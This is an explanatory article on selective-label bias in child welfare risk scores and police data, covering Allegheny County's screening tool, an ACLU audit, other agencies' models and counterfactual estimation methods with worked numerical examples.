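# Selective labels in child welfare screening and predictive policing

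## How investigation decides which outcomes are recorded

Selective labels are outcomes known only for cases that an earlier human decision made observable. A child protection agency rarely finds out what goes on in a home unless it sends a caseworker there, and a police officer rarely finds out what is in a car without searching it. Agencies in both fields build statistical models from records of past findings to help staff decide which families to investigate or which streets to patrol. Those records contain no findings for unvisited homes or unsearched cars, which can bias both the models' scores and the tests used to check them.

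### From hotline call to removal

In the United States, a child protection case usually begins with a referral, a report to a hotline about one or more children. Hotline staff either screen the referral in, which opens an investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. They screen out calls that allege nothing the law treats as abuse or neglect, give too little information to act on, or belong with another agency. People who meet children through their work, such as teachers and doctors, made 70.9% of the reports screened in during 2023, according to *Child Maltreatment 2023*, the federal Children's Bureau's annual count.

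In fiscal year 2024, agencies received about 4.365 million referrals, screened in 47.1% of them and found 532,228 children to be victims, according to federal figures in *Child Maltreatment 2024: Did Abuse and Neglect Really Decline?*, published by the policy blog Child Welfare Monitor (2026). In 2017, they had screened in 57.6%. Choices made at the hotline therefore reduced the share of referrals that could lead to any finding by about ten percentage points in seven years.

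Counties differ in how they decide which referrals to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has supplied the data for much of the research on this subject, a call screener gathers the information and consults a supervisor, who checks the county's existing records on the family and makes the decision, according to the county's public advice page, *Report child abuse & neglect*. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of how screeners might use a risk model, describes a Colorado county where a supervisor sends urgent referrals straight to investigation and a team reviews the rest the next day, spending five to ten minutes on each. Screeners often decide without visiting or speaking to the family, according to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018).

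An investigation provides information that the hotline lacks. Caseworkers interview family members and others to determine whether maltreatment occurred, whether the children are safe and whether the family needs services, according to Allegheny County's *CYF Brochure* (2022) for parents. If they judge that a child cannot safely stay at home, they can seek removal, which means placing the child elsewhere, usually in foster care.

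According to *Office Profiles CYF Aug 2020* (2020), Allegheny County received 17,734 calls in 2019. Staff screened out 7,968, assigned 7,851 to a full investigation, and attached the rest to cases already open. They accepted only 1,567 of the investigated cases for services. If a family is screened out, its child protection file may show nothing further unless someone calls again. Chouldechova and colleagues report that 53% of the children whom Allegheny screened out between April 2010 and May 2016 were referred again within two years.

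### How police records arise

Incidents enter police records either as reported crime, which victims or witnesses bring to the police, or as discovered crime, which officers find themselves on patrol or by stopping and searching people.

Whether a crime is reported to the police depends mainly on the victim. *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2025) draws on a national survey of crimes people have suffered, whether or not they told the police. Victims or others had reported almost half of all violent incidents, but the share ranged from 73% for robbery to 24% for rape and sexual assault. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) bases its national estimates on what police agencies submit, so the estimates exclude offences that never came to an agency's notice.

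The crimes police discover themselves depend on where officers go and whom they stop. Drug possession and illegally carrying a weapon seldom have a victim who will call the police, so an arrest for either usually requires an officer to be there looking.

### Scores, labels and the missing cases

A risk score is a number that a model computes from the recorded facts of a case to estimate how likely an outcome is. Developers build the model from past cases, each with its recorded facts and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is built to predict. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which has scored Allegheny County's child welfare referrals since August 2016, uses removal from home within two years as its label.

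Let X be the recorded facts about a referral, such as earlier referrals and the parents' use of public services. Let D equal 1 if screeners investigate and 0 if they do not, and let Y equal 1 if the child is in danger. A screener wants to know P(Y=1 | X), the chance of danger given the recorded facts, but Y is missing when D is 0. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on the remaining cases estimates P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the chance of danger among referrals that have these facts and that a screener decided to investigate.

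The law of total probability gives the relation between the two quantities:

P(Y=1 | X) = P(D=1 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=1) + P(D=0 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=0)

Agency records supply every term on the right except the last, the rate of danger among referrals that nobody investigated. The model's estimate is correct if that rate equals the rate among investigated referrals with the same X. The two rates would be equal if screeners chose at random among referrals with the same recorded facts, but they decide based on what callers tell them. A caller's description of a bruise, for example, may affect the decision and also be evidence of danger. If X doesn't include it, it is hidden information.

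A further condition is overlap, which means that every kind of case must have had some chance of investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. The records may therefore contain no released murder defendants for a model to learn from, and its estimate for them would be an extrapolation from other people.

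The term "selective labels" comes from research on bail. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) observed in *The Selective Labels Problem* that a court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Lenders had already faced the same problem with applicants they rejected, and they call the remedies "reject inference".

The same gap limits how a model can be tested. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. The company could check the model's decisions to refuse loans that human loan officers had made, because repayment records existed. It could not check the model's decisions to approve loans that the officers had refused. Similarly, a child welfare hotline's past records can show that a score would have spared a family a fruitless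 investigation, but they give much weaker evidence on whether it would have identified an endangered child whom the screeners passed over.

Some outcomes still go unrecorded when a model takes over the decision. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker who publishes a model, scores each case, and sees the outcome only when the score clears a threshold. The model's errors then help determine which outcomes are available to correct it.

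### Two groups with the same true rate

An invented example shows how much depends on the way uninvestigated referrals are counted. Groups A and B each have 1,000 referrals, with one child per referral, and 100 of the children in each group are in danger. Screeners investigate 600 referrals in group A and find 80 of the endangered children. In group B they investigate 300 and find 60.

| | Group A | Group B |
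|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Endangered children | 100 | 100 |
| Referrals investigated | 600 | 300 |
| Endangered children found | 80 | 60 |
| Rate among investigated referrals | 13.3% | 20% |
| Rate if uninvestigated referrals count as safe | 8% | 6% |
| True rate | 10% | 10% |

An analyst who trains a model only on investigated referrals will estimate a higher risk for group B (20%) than for group A (13.3%). Screeners investigated fewer referrals in group B and chose only the more alarming ones, so a larger share of their investigations found an endangered child. The estimates leave out the endangered children the screeners missed, who number 20 among the 400 uninvestigated referrals in group A and 40 among the 700 in group B.

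If the analyst keeps all 2,000 referrals and codes the uninvestigated ones as safe, the order reverses and group A looks riskier, 8% against 6%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses this kind of record as a product, D × Y in the notation used here. The label is 1 only if someone investigated (D=1) and there was danger to find (Y=1). A model trained on it estimates P(D=1 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the investigation rate multiplied by the rate at which investigations find danger. That is 0.6 × 0.133, or 8%, for group A and 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, for group B.

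The true rates are equal, so which group the model overrates relative to the other depends only on the coding. Ten times as many referrals handled the same way would give the same percentages, so more data of this kind would not help.

The closest study of the second coding comes from medicine. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examined clinical models whose developers had counted untested patients as healthy. Developers do this because a model built only from tested patients may apply only to the small fraction whom doctors choose to test. Chang and colleagues showed, by proof and by simulation, that unequal testing does not always produce unequal accuracy. If the recorded facts have the same distribution in two groups and carry the same risk in both, a model cannot tell the groups apart and performs equally well on each. Gaps can open when the groups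 differ in either respect and doctors miss more of the sick patients in one of them. The invented example likewise requires the model to have the group among its facts, or something correlated with it, such as a neighbourhood or a history of public benefits.

In police data, unrecorded crime usually appears as an absence of crime. A child welfare hotline keeps a record of each referral it screens out, so an analyst can see which referrals were not investigated and decide how to handle them. But a drug sale that no officer saw and no neighbour reported leaves no record, so the street where it happened shows the same zero as a street where nothing happened. Suppose two districts had 100 drug sales each, and patrols discovered 80 in one and 60 in the other. A model trained on the counts would rate the first district a third riskier.

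*Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* studies crime prediction from traffic stop records. Each record contains facts about the driver and the setting, whether the officer searched, and the result, so the analyst can at least see which stopped drivers were not searched. Child protection data have a gap at an earlier stage, similar to the one in police data, because children whom nobody reports are never recorded.

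### Three separate faults

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates five sources of bias in labels, which critics and developers often treat as a single defect called "biased data". Three of them matter most here, partly because fixing one does nothing to fix another.

The problem described so far is that an agency does not know what it would have found in the cases it did not investigate. It can address this by investigating some of the cases it would normally pass over or by making assumptions about them.

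Other outcomes are visible for everyone, but the decision to investigate can change them. One example is re-referral, a new hotline report about a child within a set time. The hotline can log a re-referral whether or not the earlier call was investigated, but an investigation may bring services that help the family and so make another call less likely.

Suppose that 100 families have the same recorded facts. Screeners investigated 80 of them, and 10% of those were re-referred. They screened out the other 20, and 40% of those were re-referred. In total, 16 of the 100 families were re-referred, so a model trained on all of them predicts a 16% risk. A screener who trusts that low figure screens out the next family with the same facts. If the investigated families were otherwise like the rest, that family's risk of re-referral after being screened out is 40%.

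In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) use Y⁰ for the outcome if screeners close a case and Y¹ for the outcome if they investigate. The records hold only one of the two for any child. The usual model estimates the average of Y, the recorded outcome, whatever screeners did. A screener needs the average of Y⁰, which is the counterfactual risk if the agency closes the case. Coston and colleagues warn that the usual model understates the risk for families whom investigation used to help. Training only on screened-out cases can correct this, but only if there is overlap and no hidden information.

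Selective labels are easy to overlook when building a risk model. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for risk models in child welfare and two other fields. With no hint about the problem, none of the six earlier models handled it in the child welfare task, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of their responses. In 57% of the newer models' responses, the text acknowledged that screening affects outcomes, but the code did not account for it. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of responses handled the problem correctly.

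The last fault is that the label may be only a proxy for the harm or crime of interest, as removal is for severe maltreatment and arrest is for offending. This fault would remain even if an agency investigated every referral, because removal depends on what caseworkers and courts decide as well as on what happened to the child.

An investigator's finding of maltreatment is also a proxy, and it depends on the law. The blog Child Welfare Monitor reports that in 2024 Maine found 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey 1.2, and that this difference is unlikely to reflect the true rates. Texas has narrowed its definition of neglect and New York has raised the standard of evidence, so the same facts can receive a different label in a later year. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to re-arrest, which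 depends on who reports crime and on how heavily officers police an area. They suggest checking whether a conclusion holds across several proxies, which gives some reassurance unless all the proxies are distorted in the same way.

A single label, such as re-arrest before trial, can have all three faults. If the judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether the defendant would have been re-arrested. If the defendant is released, supervision may change the chance of a new offence, and whether an offence leads to an arrest depends partly on the police.

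## What the child welfare scores were trained to predict

According to public documents and audits, three child welfare scores were each built to predict something that a child protection agency does or confirms. The Allegheny tool predicts a child's removal from home. A national alert system in South America predicts entry into a programme that separates children from their families, and a model in New York City predicts a finding of physical or sexual abuse.

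### Allegheny's two models

In 2014 Allegheny County invited proposals for making better use of its records and chose a research team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The county's Department of Human Services later published the team's methods, two outside evaluations and its own answers to common questions in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

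The tool is meant for referrals that screeners are free to close. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse or severe neglect, and these made up 17% of reports in 2015. Screeners have discretion over the rest, and they screened out 52% of 116,436 such referrals between April 2010 and May 2016.

Allegheny links records that most counties keep separate. For each person named in a call, the developers could see earlier referrals, jail bookings, juvenile probation, public benefits, and publicly funded treatment for mental illness or addiction. They made more than 800 variables from these records and from local poverty rates.

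The developers described the selective labels problem without using the name. To measure a child's underlying risk, they wrote, they would need to follow children for two years after a referral on which nobody had acted, and no agency has such data. They therefore built two models, each tied to a decision that screeners had already made. With X for the recorded facts and D for the decision to investigate, as before, the models estimated:

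- P(removal within two years | X, D=1), from investigated referrals
- P(re-referral within two years | X, D=0), from referrals that screeners had closed

Courts removed 13% of the investigated children within two years. They also removed 5% of the children whom screeners had screened out, presumably after a new referral, but the first model's training data did not include those removals.

The tool turns each child's estimated chance into a score from 1 to 20. Each point covers 5% of the child records in the developers' test data, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%. The score is a rank and can't be read as a probability. In tests of the second version, about 55% of the children who scored 20 went into care within two years.

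| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In use | August 2016 to November 2018 | From December 2018 |
| Label | Removal if investigated; re-referral if screened out | Removal if investigated |
| Referrals used | April 2010 to April 2014 | April 2010 to July 2014 |
| Variables given weight | 112 of more than 800 | 126 of 451 |
| Added | – | Birth records; the current allegation |
| Dropped | – | Public benefits; most mental health fields |
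| AUC for removal | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The last row gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The developers first reported about 0.77 for version 1. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this was too high, because one sibling could be in the training data and another in the test data.

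A high score changes the default decision. In version 1, a high removal score triggered a "mandatory screen-in" alert. The threshold was set to catch as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment. Version 2 defaulted to an investigation when any child on the referral scored above 17 and the household included a child of 16 or younger. By April 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the rule required a score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 in the household. Referrals with scores of 1 to 12 now close by default if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do so.

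### Why the county dropped re-referral

The county gave several reasons for dropping the re-referral model in version 2. Repeated calls may reflect a custody dispute, in which the same people keep reporting each other. Screeners found that many calls with high re-referral scores did not seem to need investigation. Black children are most over-represented at the hotline call stage, so a model that predicts future calls tends to over-represent them too. A comparison with hospital injury records also suggested that the re-referral scores added nothing to the removal scores.

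These are good reasons to distrust re-referral as a proxy, but the county's decision to drop it had drawbacks. Re-referral was the only label the developers had taken from families whose referrals screeners had closed without investigation. It was also closer to the screener's question of what will happen if nobody investigates. Version 2 drew on 82,211 child records, one for each child on each referral, but the developers trained and tested it only on the 45,801 that screeners had investigated, leaving out the other 44%. The tool still scores the kind of families whose referrals screeners used to close, by treating them like investigated families with the same recorded facts.

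The removal label therefore has all three faults. The labels are selective because nobody knows which of the closed referrals would have ended in removal had a caseworker visited. Removal is also a proxy for harm. Finally, the decision to investigate affects the outcome. The developers reduced this last fault by training only on investigated cases, which gives the score a definite meaning as the chance of removal if the county investigates. But the score will still understate the need of families whom an investigation helps, for instance by getting a parent into addiction treatment so that the children can stay at home.

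### The argument over removal

The developers considered other labels, but they could not use a finding of maltreatment because it has no very meaningful definition for the referrals that screeners have discretion over. Deaths and near-deaths are objective but rare. The developers counted 21 children who died or were critically injured through maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral made between April 2010 and February 2015. Screeners had closed 10 of those referrals. Removal is far more common. It is one of the most extreme steps an agency can take, so it shows that someone was seriously worried about the child.

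The county also argues that the outcome is "reasonably independent" of its own child welfare system, because a judge decides on removal and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. This seems to us the weakest part of its case. A judge can reject some unjustified removals, but the county's caseworkers decide which families to investigate and which removals to seek. A child they never visit will not normally come before the court, so the hearings do not add the removals that caseworkers missed.

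The developers conceded part of this in their account of version 2, writing that there were "valid concerns" that a model trained on removal predicts the system's response rather than the underlying risk to the child. They responded by comparing the scores with hospital records, which the agency does not create.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The department's 2024 review of the research describes it more narrowly and accurately, as the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order removal. A reader of the web page could take a low score to mean that a child is safe, but it means that few investigated children with similar records went into care.

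The county's practical case for the tool compares it with screeners' earlier decisions. Screeners had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk referrals, and only 1% of those investigations led to removal within two years. They had also closed one in four of the referrals that the tool would have flagged. The first finding is fairly solid, at least for removal, because the county saw how those investigations ended. The second depends on the model's estimates for families outside its training data. The county reports that nine in ten of these families were re-referred, but it later judged re-referral too weak a label to use.

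Erin Dalton, the department's director, told the Associated Press in 2022, in a report carried by the Pulitzer Center, that staff should not have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". That is an argument for giving screeners some summary of the records, but it doesn't settle which outcome the summary should predict.

### What the ACLU audit found

*The Devil is in the Details* is a 2023 audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that does statistical work on rights abuses. The county gave the auditors de-identified records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, which were very similar to the data behind version 2. It also supplied the weights for several versions and three months of live scores from early 2021.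 The auditors did most of their analysis on the model in use in July 2021, a slightly updated version 2. A third version had replaced it by the time they published.

The auditors looked first at how the developers had chosen variables. In version 1, the developers had kept a variable only if it passed a statistical cut-off, which they called "rather arbitrary" in a footnote. The auditors retrained the newer model without certain groups of variables to see how much such choices mattered. Leaving out juvenile probation records lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. So did leaving out the variables that record whether a person had *ever* been in jail, on probation or eligible for benefits, which stay with a family permanently. Leaving out both groups and the mental health variables together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

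The choice matters much more to particular families. The probation flag marked 27% of referrals involving a Black household and 9% of the others. Removing the probation data cut the share of flagged households labelled high risk by more than 10%. The auditors also found that, among people who differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used public mental health services, those with that history scored up to three points higher. Families who pay for private treatment are unlikely to appear in the data.

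This is good evidence that the developers could have built a model with nearly the same AUC that burdened families with such records less, but weaker evidence about which model would be better at finding children in danger. The AUC measures how well a score predicts removal among families the county investigated, so it doesn't reflect whether a variable helps or misleads in identifying endangered children in referrals closed without investigation. The auditors make clear that they used the county's own measure without endorsing it.

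The auditors' second finding is that the tool scores each child but shows the screener one result for the whole referral, based on the highest score. In their example, three children aged 5, 10 and 15 score 5, 10 and 18. The hotline call is about the youngest, but the family falls under the high-risk rule because of the eldest's score. The county justifies this by saying that staff must assess every child named on a referral, not only the subject of the call. It followed this policy before it had the tool.

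Taking the highest score increases the share of referrals rated high risk. In the developers' figures, 15% of child records score 18 or more by construction, but about 24% of referrals met the high-risk rule in the tests of version 2. The effect also differs by race. When the auditors scored children one at a time, Black and non-Black children received most scores at similar rates. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households were rated high risk. Household size does not explain the gap. Larger households have more chances of a high score, but Black households scored higher on average than non-Black households of the same size.

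The auditors appear to have calculated these shares on the developers' test data, which came from investigated referrals, so the shares may not hold for all hotline calls. However, the county's own figures for live scores show a gap in the same direction. Up to the end of 2017, 47% of Black children and 39% of white children scored between 15 and 20.

The developers had checked whether a flag meant the same thing for Black and non-Black children. Flagged Black children were 3.1 times as likely to be removed as unflagged Black children, and for non-Black children the ratio was 3.2. The developers even suggested that the model scored non-Black children slightly too high. But this check assumes that removal accurately measures harm. If caseworkers and courts remove Black children more readily than white children in the same danger, a biased score would pass. The audit can't settle whether the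 gap shows bias either, because it had no other measure of harm.

Race is not one of the inputs. HRDAG's account, *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, lists it as one, but the county's documents contradict this. The developers tested version 1 with and without race. Black children made up 56% of the mandatory group with race included and 51% without it, compared with 37% of all the children scored. The county left race out, and the developers warned that other variables, such as criminal justice history, would carry some of the same information.

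The auditors also worry that the tool influences who is investigated, which affects who is removed and therefore the labels used to judge the tool's accuracy. This feedback loop does not affect the training of the first two versions, because their outcome records end by July 2016, the month before screeners saw their first score. It would affect any version trained on later referrals.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received no reply when the paper was published. A separate ACLU summary reports that the tool's designers did not respond either. In its 2024 review of the research, the county defends the tool on other grounds, mainly that racial gaps in investigations narrowed after it came into use. That claim is about the combined decisions of screeners and the tool, so it could be true even if the audit's findings about the scores are correct.

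### An alert system for 3.9 million children

A similar choice of label had gone largely unseen elsewhere. Eticas, which audits algorithms, examined a national childhood alert system in the Southern Cone of South America in 2019 and 2020. It delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) summarises the findings without naming the country, as confidentiality terms require. The paper is the only public account of the audit, and outsiders can't check it. It also argues for more funding of audits, which is the work Eticas does.

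The system uses 280 variables from seven administrative sources and covers 3.9 million children. Every month, without requiring a hotline call, it produces priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas and suggests an alert for any child in the top 5% of estimated risk.

Its label is entry into a protection programme that involves separation from the family. The auditors found that this label was chosen from five candidates because the model could predict it best. They objected that it was not the closest of the five to what the system is supposed to detect, namely violations of children's rights. Many children who suffer severe violations never enter such a programme because it is full, a judge decides against placing them, or the agency never hears of them.

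Choosing a label by how well a model predicts it is risky in child welfare screening. An agency's past decisions are likely to be easier to predict from administrative records than harm inside a home, because the agency based them on much the same information. This method therefore tends to select the label that most closely follows the agency's habits.

The label has all three faults. Children the agency never noticed are coded as safe, just as the uninvestigated referrals were in the invented example. Separation is a proxy for a violation of rights, and help from a local office can prevent a separation.

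The makers reported an AUC of 0.94, but this mostly reflects the correct ranking of the many children who were never likely to be separated, since only about 3 children in 1,000 are. At the alert threshold, the model flagged 73% of the children who were later separated. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated and the model would flag about 219 of them. If it flagged 5,000 children in total, about 4% of the alerts would be followed by a separation. Some of the other flagged children may well have needed help, but the label can't show which.

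The auditors also found that the model rated citizen children high-risk at 1.62 times the rate for foreign children. Migrant children often lack a national identity number, so they are probably under-represented in the data, and the lower rate may reflect missing records more than safer homes. Children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to be rated high-risk. Indigenous children also had higher predicted risk than others, although the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model.

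The developers excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information on their parents, from both training and testing, but the system scored them anyway. The test results therefore don't show how well the scores work for these children.

### New York's model

New York City's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services, uses its score at a different point. New York City's *LL35* (2025), the 2024 edition of a yearly list of algorithmic tools required by city law, includes the "Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol Tool", first used in May 2018. The tool predicts the likelihood of "substantiated allegations of physical or sex abuse within the next 24 months". An allegation is substantiated when investigators conclude that the evidence supports it.

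Around day 10 of an investigation, the agency calculates a score for every child involved and assigns the investigation the highest of their scores. A quality assurance unit then reviews about 3,000 active investigations a year, chosen from those with the highest scores. The agency does not use the score to decide which calls to investigate.

It is harder to establish who is in the training data. The city's yearly lists don't describe it in detail, according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026). The fullest account comes from a news investigation, The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). According to Defector's summary of that investigation, the model uses 279 variables and draws on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. These can't be the whole training set, since a model also needs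 cases without harm to tell the two apart. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* gives a different period, 2009 to 2017, for this model and for a companion model that the agency uses with families in preventive services. The digital rights group EFF complained in June 2025 that both the number of cases and any testing the agency had done were unclear. We have not found a primary document that resolves the dates.

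The model was very probably still in use in 2026. New York City's *LL35* (2026), which covers 2025, still has a section for the agency. Defector, which links to *LL35*, reported in August 2026 that the agency's original score had grown into a set of six algorithms. It described the original as a working tool.

New York avoids part of Allegheny's problem because its agency scores only children it is already investigating. If the developers trained the model on investigated children, which seems likely but is not documented, the children it scores resemble those in its training data. The labels are still selective, because a later finding of abuse requires someone to report the family again and the agency to investigate that report. Abuse that nobody reports in those 24 months counts as no abuse.

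The other two faults are present too. The current investigation, or the extra review that a high score brings, may lead the agency to remove a child or provide services, and either step can prevent the abuse that the model predicted. A substantiated allegation is also a proxy, like any investigator's finding. It is arguably a closer proxy than removal because it concerns a specific kind of harm, but it leaves out neglect.

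The variables include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and past contact with the agency, even where that contact led to no finding. According to Defector, the agency says the algorithms need no public oversight because they only set priorities for review and make no final decisions. Its own technical audit of the original model "found substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which it attributes partly to genuine differences between the groups. That may be right, but the agency can't show it with this label, because a group that people report more often, or whose cases investigators confirm more readily, would also have more substantiated allegations.

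## Re-estimating risk from Allegheny's hotline records

Whatever label an agency chooses, it never observes what would have happened to a family if the screener had decided differently. It can try to estimate this from its records, using the outcomes of similar families that received the other decision. Researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, have tried this on Allegheny County's hotline calls. Their basic method works only if the records contain every fact that both influenced the screener and is relevant to the outcome.

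### Three assumptions

Coston and colleagues wanted to know how likely a new referral is if the hotline closes a call with recorded facts X, which is E[Y⁰ | X] in the notation used earlier. They needed three assumptions to estimate it from the records.

Consistency means that the outcome recorded for a closed call is the outcome that closing the call produces. It would fail if the decision about one family changed what happened to another, for example if an investigation led a violent man to move in with relatives who also had a closed call. Coston and colleagues thought such effects unlikely, and they assigned the same decision to all the children in a family.

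No hidden information means that, among calls with the same recorded facts, the ones screeners investigated would have had the same outcomes on average as the ones they closed, if screeners had closed them all. No one can test this from the records, because they don't show what would have happened if an investigated call had been closed. Coston and colleagues considered the assumption reasonable because their data included the type of allegation and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger. But a code for the type of allegation leaves out most of what the caller described.

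Overlap here means that screeners closed some calls of every kind. Pennsylvania requires an investigation when a call alleges abuse or severe neglect, so those calls don't meet this condition. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out calls on which the decision was almost certain, since screeners don't need a score for them. This is reasonable for a tool that only advises, but the estimates then don't cover those families, and the records can't show whether a decision that screeners always make is right.

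Under these assumptions:

E[Y⁰ | X] = E[Y⁰ | X, D=0] = E[Y | X, D=0]

If there is no hidden information, the closed calls with facts X can represent all calls with facts X. Consistency means that the recorded outcome Y for those closed calls equals Y⁰. Overlap guarantees that there are closed calls for every X.

### Weighting the closed calls

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls, and the only fact on record is whether the family has a past case.

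| | Past case | No past case | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Calls closed | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Closed calls followed by a re-referral | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Re-referral rate among closed calls | 30% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Chance that screeners close the call | 25% | 75% | 55% |
| Weight of each closed call | 4 | 1.33 | – |
| Weighted re-referrals | 120 | 60 | 180 |

The raw rate among closed calls, 13.6%, understates the risk across all hotline calls. Riskier families, those with a past case, account for 40% of all calls, but screeners closed only a quarter of those, so these families account for only 18% of closed calls.

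Inverse weighting corrects the mix by counting each closed call as 1 divided by its chance of closure. Each closed call with a past case stands for four calls, itself and three that screeners investigated. The weighted total is 180 re-referrals in 1,000 calls, or 18%. In symbols, with π(X) for the chance of investigation, the estimate is:

(1/n) × Σ [(1 − D) / (1 − π(X))] × Y

The factor 1 − D drops the investigated calls from the sum, 1 − π(X) is the chance of closure, and Y is 1 if a re-referral followed.

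The analyst can reach the same figure by modelling the outcome. Let m(X) be the estimated risk if screeners close a call with facts X. This risk is 30% for calls with a past case and 10% for calls without one. Averaging m(X) over all 1,000 calls, including the investigated ones, gives (400 × 0.3 + 600 × 0.1) / 1,000, or 18%. Coston and colleagues call this the plug-in estimate.

Now suppose that screeners had investigated every call with a past case. The chance of closure for these calls would be zero, so the weight would be 1 divided by 0, which is undefined. The other 600 calls still imply 60 re-referrals, but the records don't show how many of the remaining 400 would have led to a re-referral if closed. The true rate could be anything from 6%, if none would have, to 46%, if all would have. A regression model can still produce an estimate by extending the pattern from the 600 calls to the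 400, but no data support that extension.

Estimates become unstable well before that point. If screeners had closed only 4 of the 400 calls, each of the 4 would represent 100 calls, and one more re-referral among them would raise the estimate for the whole hotline by ten percentage points.

The weighted estimate can also be wrong because screeners acted on information that isn't in the records, and no calculation on those records would reveal the error. Suppose screeners closed the past-case calls that sounded least worrying, and half of the 300 they investigated would have led to a re-referral if closed. The true total would be 30 + 150 + 60, or 24%, but the weighted estimate would still be 18%. Weighting and similar methods tend to understate the risk of closing calls when screeners are good at hearing danger in them. Other methods allow for unrecorded information, but they often give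 a range instead of a single estimate.

### Combining the two models

In real data, with hundreds of variables, the analyst has to estimate both π(X) and m(X), and either model may be wrong. The doubly robust estimate uses both:

(1/n) × Σ { m(X) + [(1 − D) / (1 − π(X))] × (Y − m(X)) }

The doubly robust estimator starts from the plug-in estimate m(X) for every call. For closed calls, where the outcome is on record, it adds the error Y − m(X), multiplied by the inverse weight so that each closed call also corrects the estimates for the investigated calls it represents.

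In the example, if the outcome model wrongly predicts a 20% risk for past-case families, the plug-in estimate falls to 14%. But the 100 closed past-case calls led to 30 re-referrals, 10 more than the model predicted. With a weight of 4, those 10 add 40 re-referrals, which brings the total from 140 back to 180.

Suppose instead that the outcome model is right and the decision model wrongly puts the chance of closure for these families at 50%. Inverse weighting alone would give 12%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 18%, because the outcome model's misses sum to zero, and multiplying that sum by the wrong weight still gives zero.

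If both models are wrong in these ways, the combined estimate is 16%, which is still too low but closer to the truth than the 14% or 12% that each wrong model gives alone. The remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it shrinks quickly as both improve. Combining the models reduces the error from fitting them badly, but not the error from hidden information or missing overlap, which would remain even if both models were fitted perfectly.

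### Three tests of the same two models

Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 Allegheny calls, each with over 1,000 variables, to predict re-referral within six months. They trained an ordinary model on all the calls, ignoring what screeners had decided, and a counterfactual model on only the closed calls, then compared the two in three ways.

| Test | What the test counts as the outcome | Result |
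|---|---|---|
| Observed | Whatever happened, for all calls | Ordinary model looks better |
| Closed calls only | Whatever happened after closing | About equal |
| Doubly robust | Estimated outcome if closed, for all calls | Counterfactual model looks better |

The observed test favours the ordinary model because both make the same mistake. If an investigation helped a family and no new call came, the test counts that family's high score as an error. The closed-calls test avoids this, but it doesn't measure how the models perform on families that screeners chose to investigate. In the doubly robust test, the ordinary model understated the risk for both Black and white families, while the counterfactual model was well calibrated for both, with predicted rates that matched the estimated ones.

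The doubly robust test partly depends on the model it evaluates. For an investigated call, D is 1, so the correction term is zero and the test uses m(X) as the outcome, which in this study was the counterfactual model's own prediction. The weighted corrections from closed calls make up for this on average if the three assumptions hold. But if screeners relied on information missing from the data, the model and the test share the same error, and the model will still score well.

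Coston and colleagues therefore also ran the test on simulated data, for which they knew what would have happened under either decision. Intervention cut the risk of a bad outcome by 90%, so the observed rate was 17%, but would have been 40% without intervention. The ordinary model again scored better on observed outcomes, although the counterfactual model was actually better, and the doubly robust test came closest to the truth. Adding the decision to the ordinary model as a variable did not fix the problem. The simulation confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, as they did here by design.

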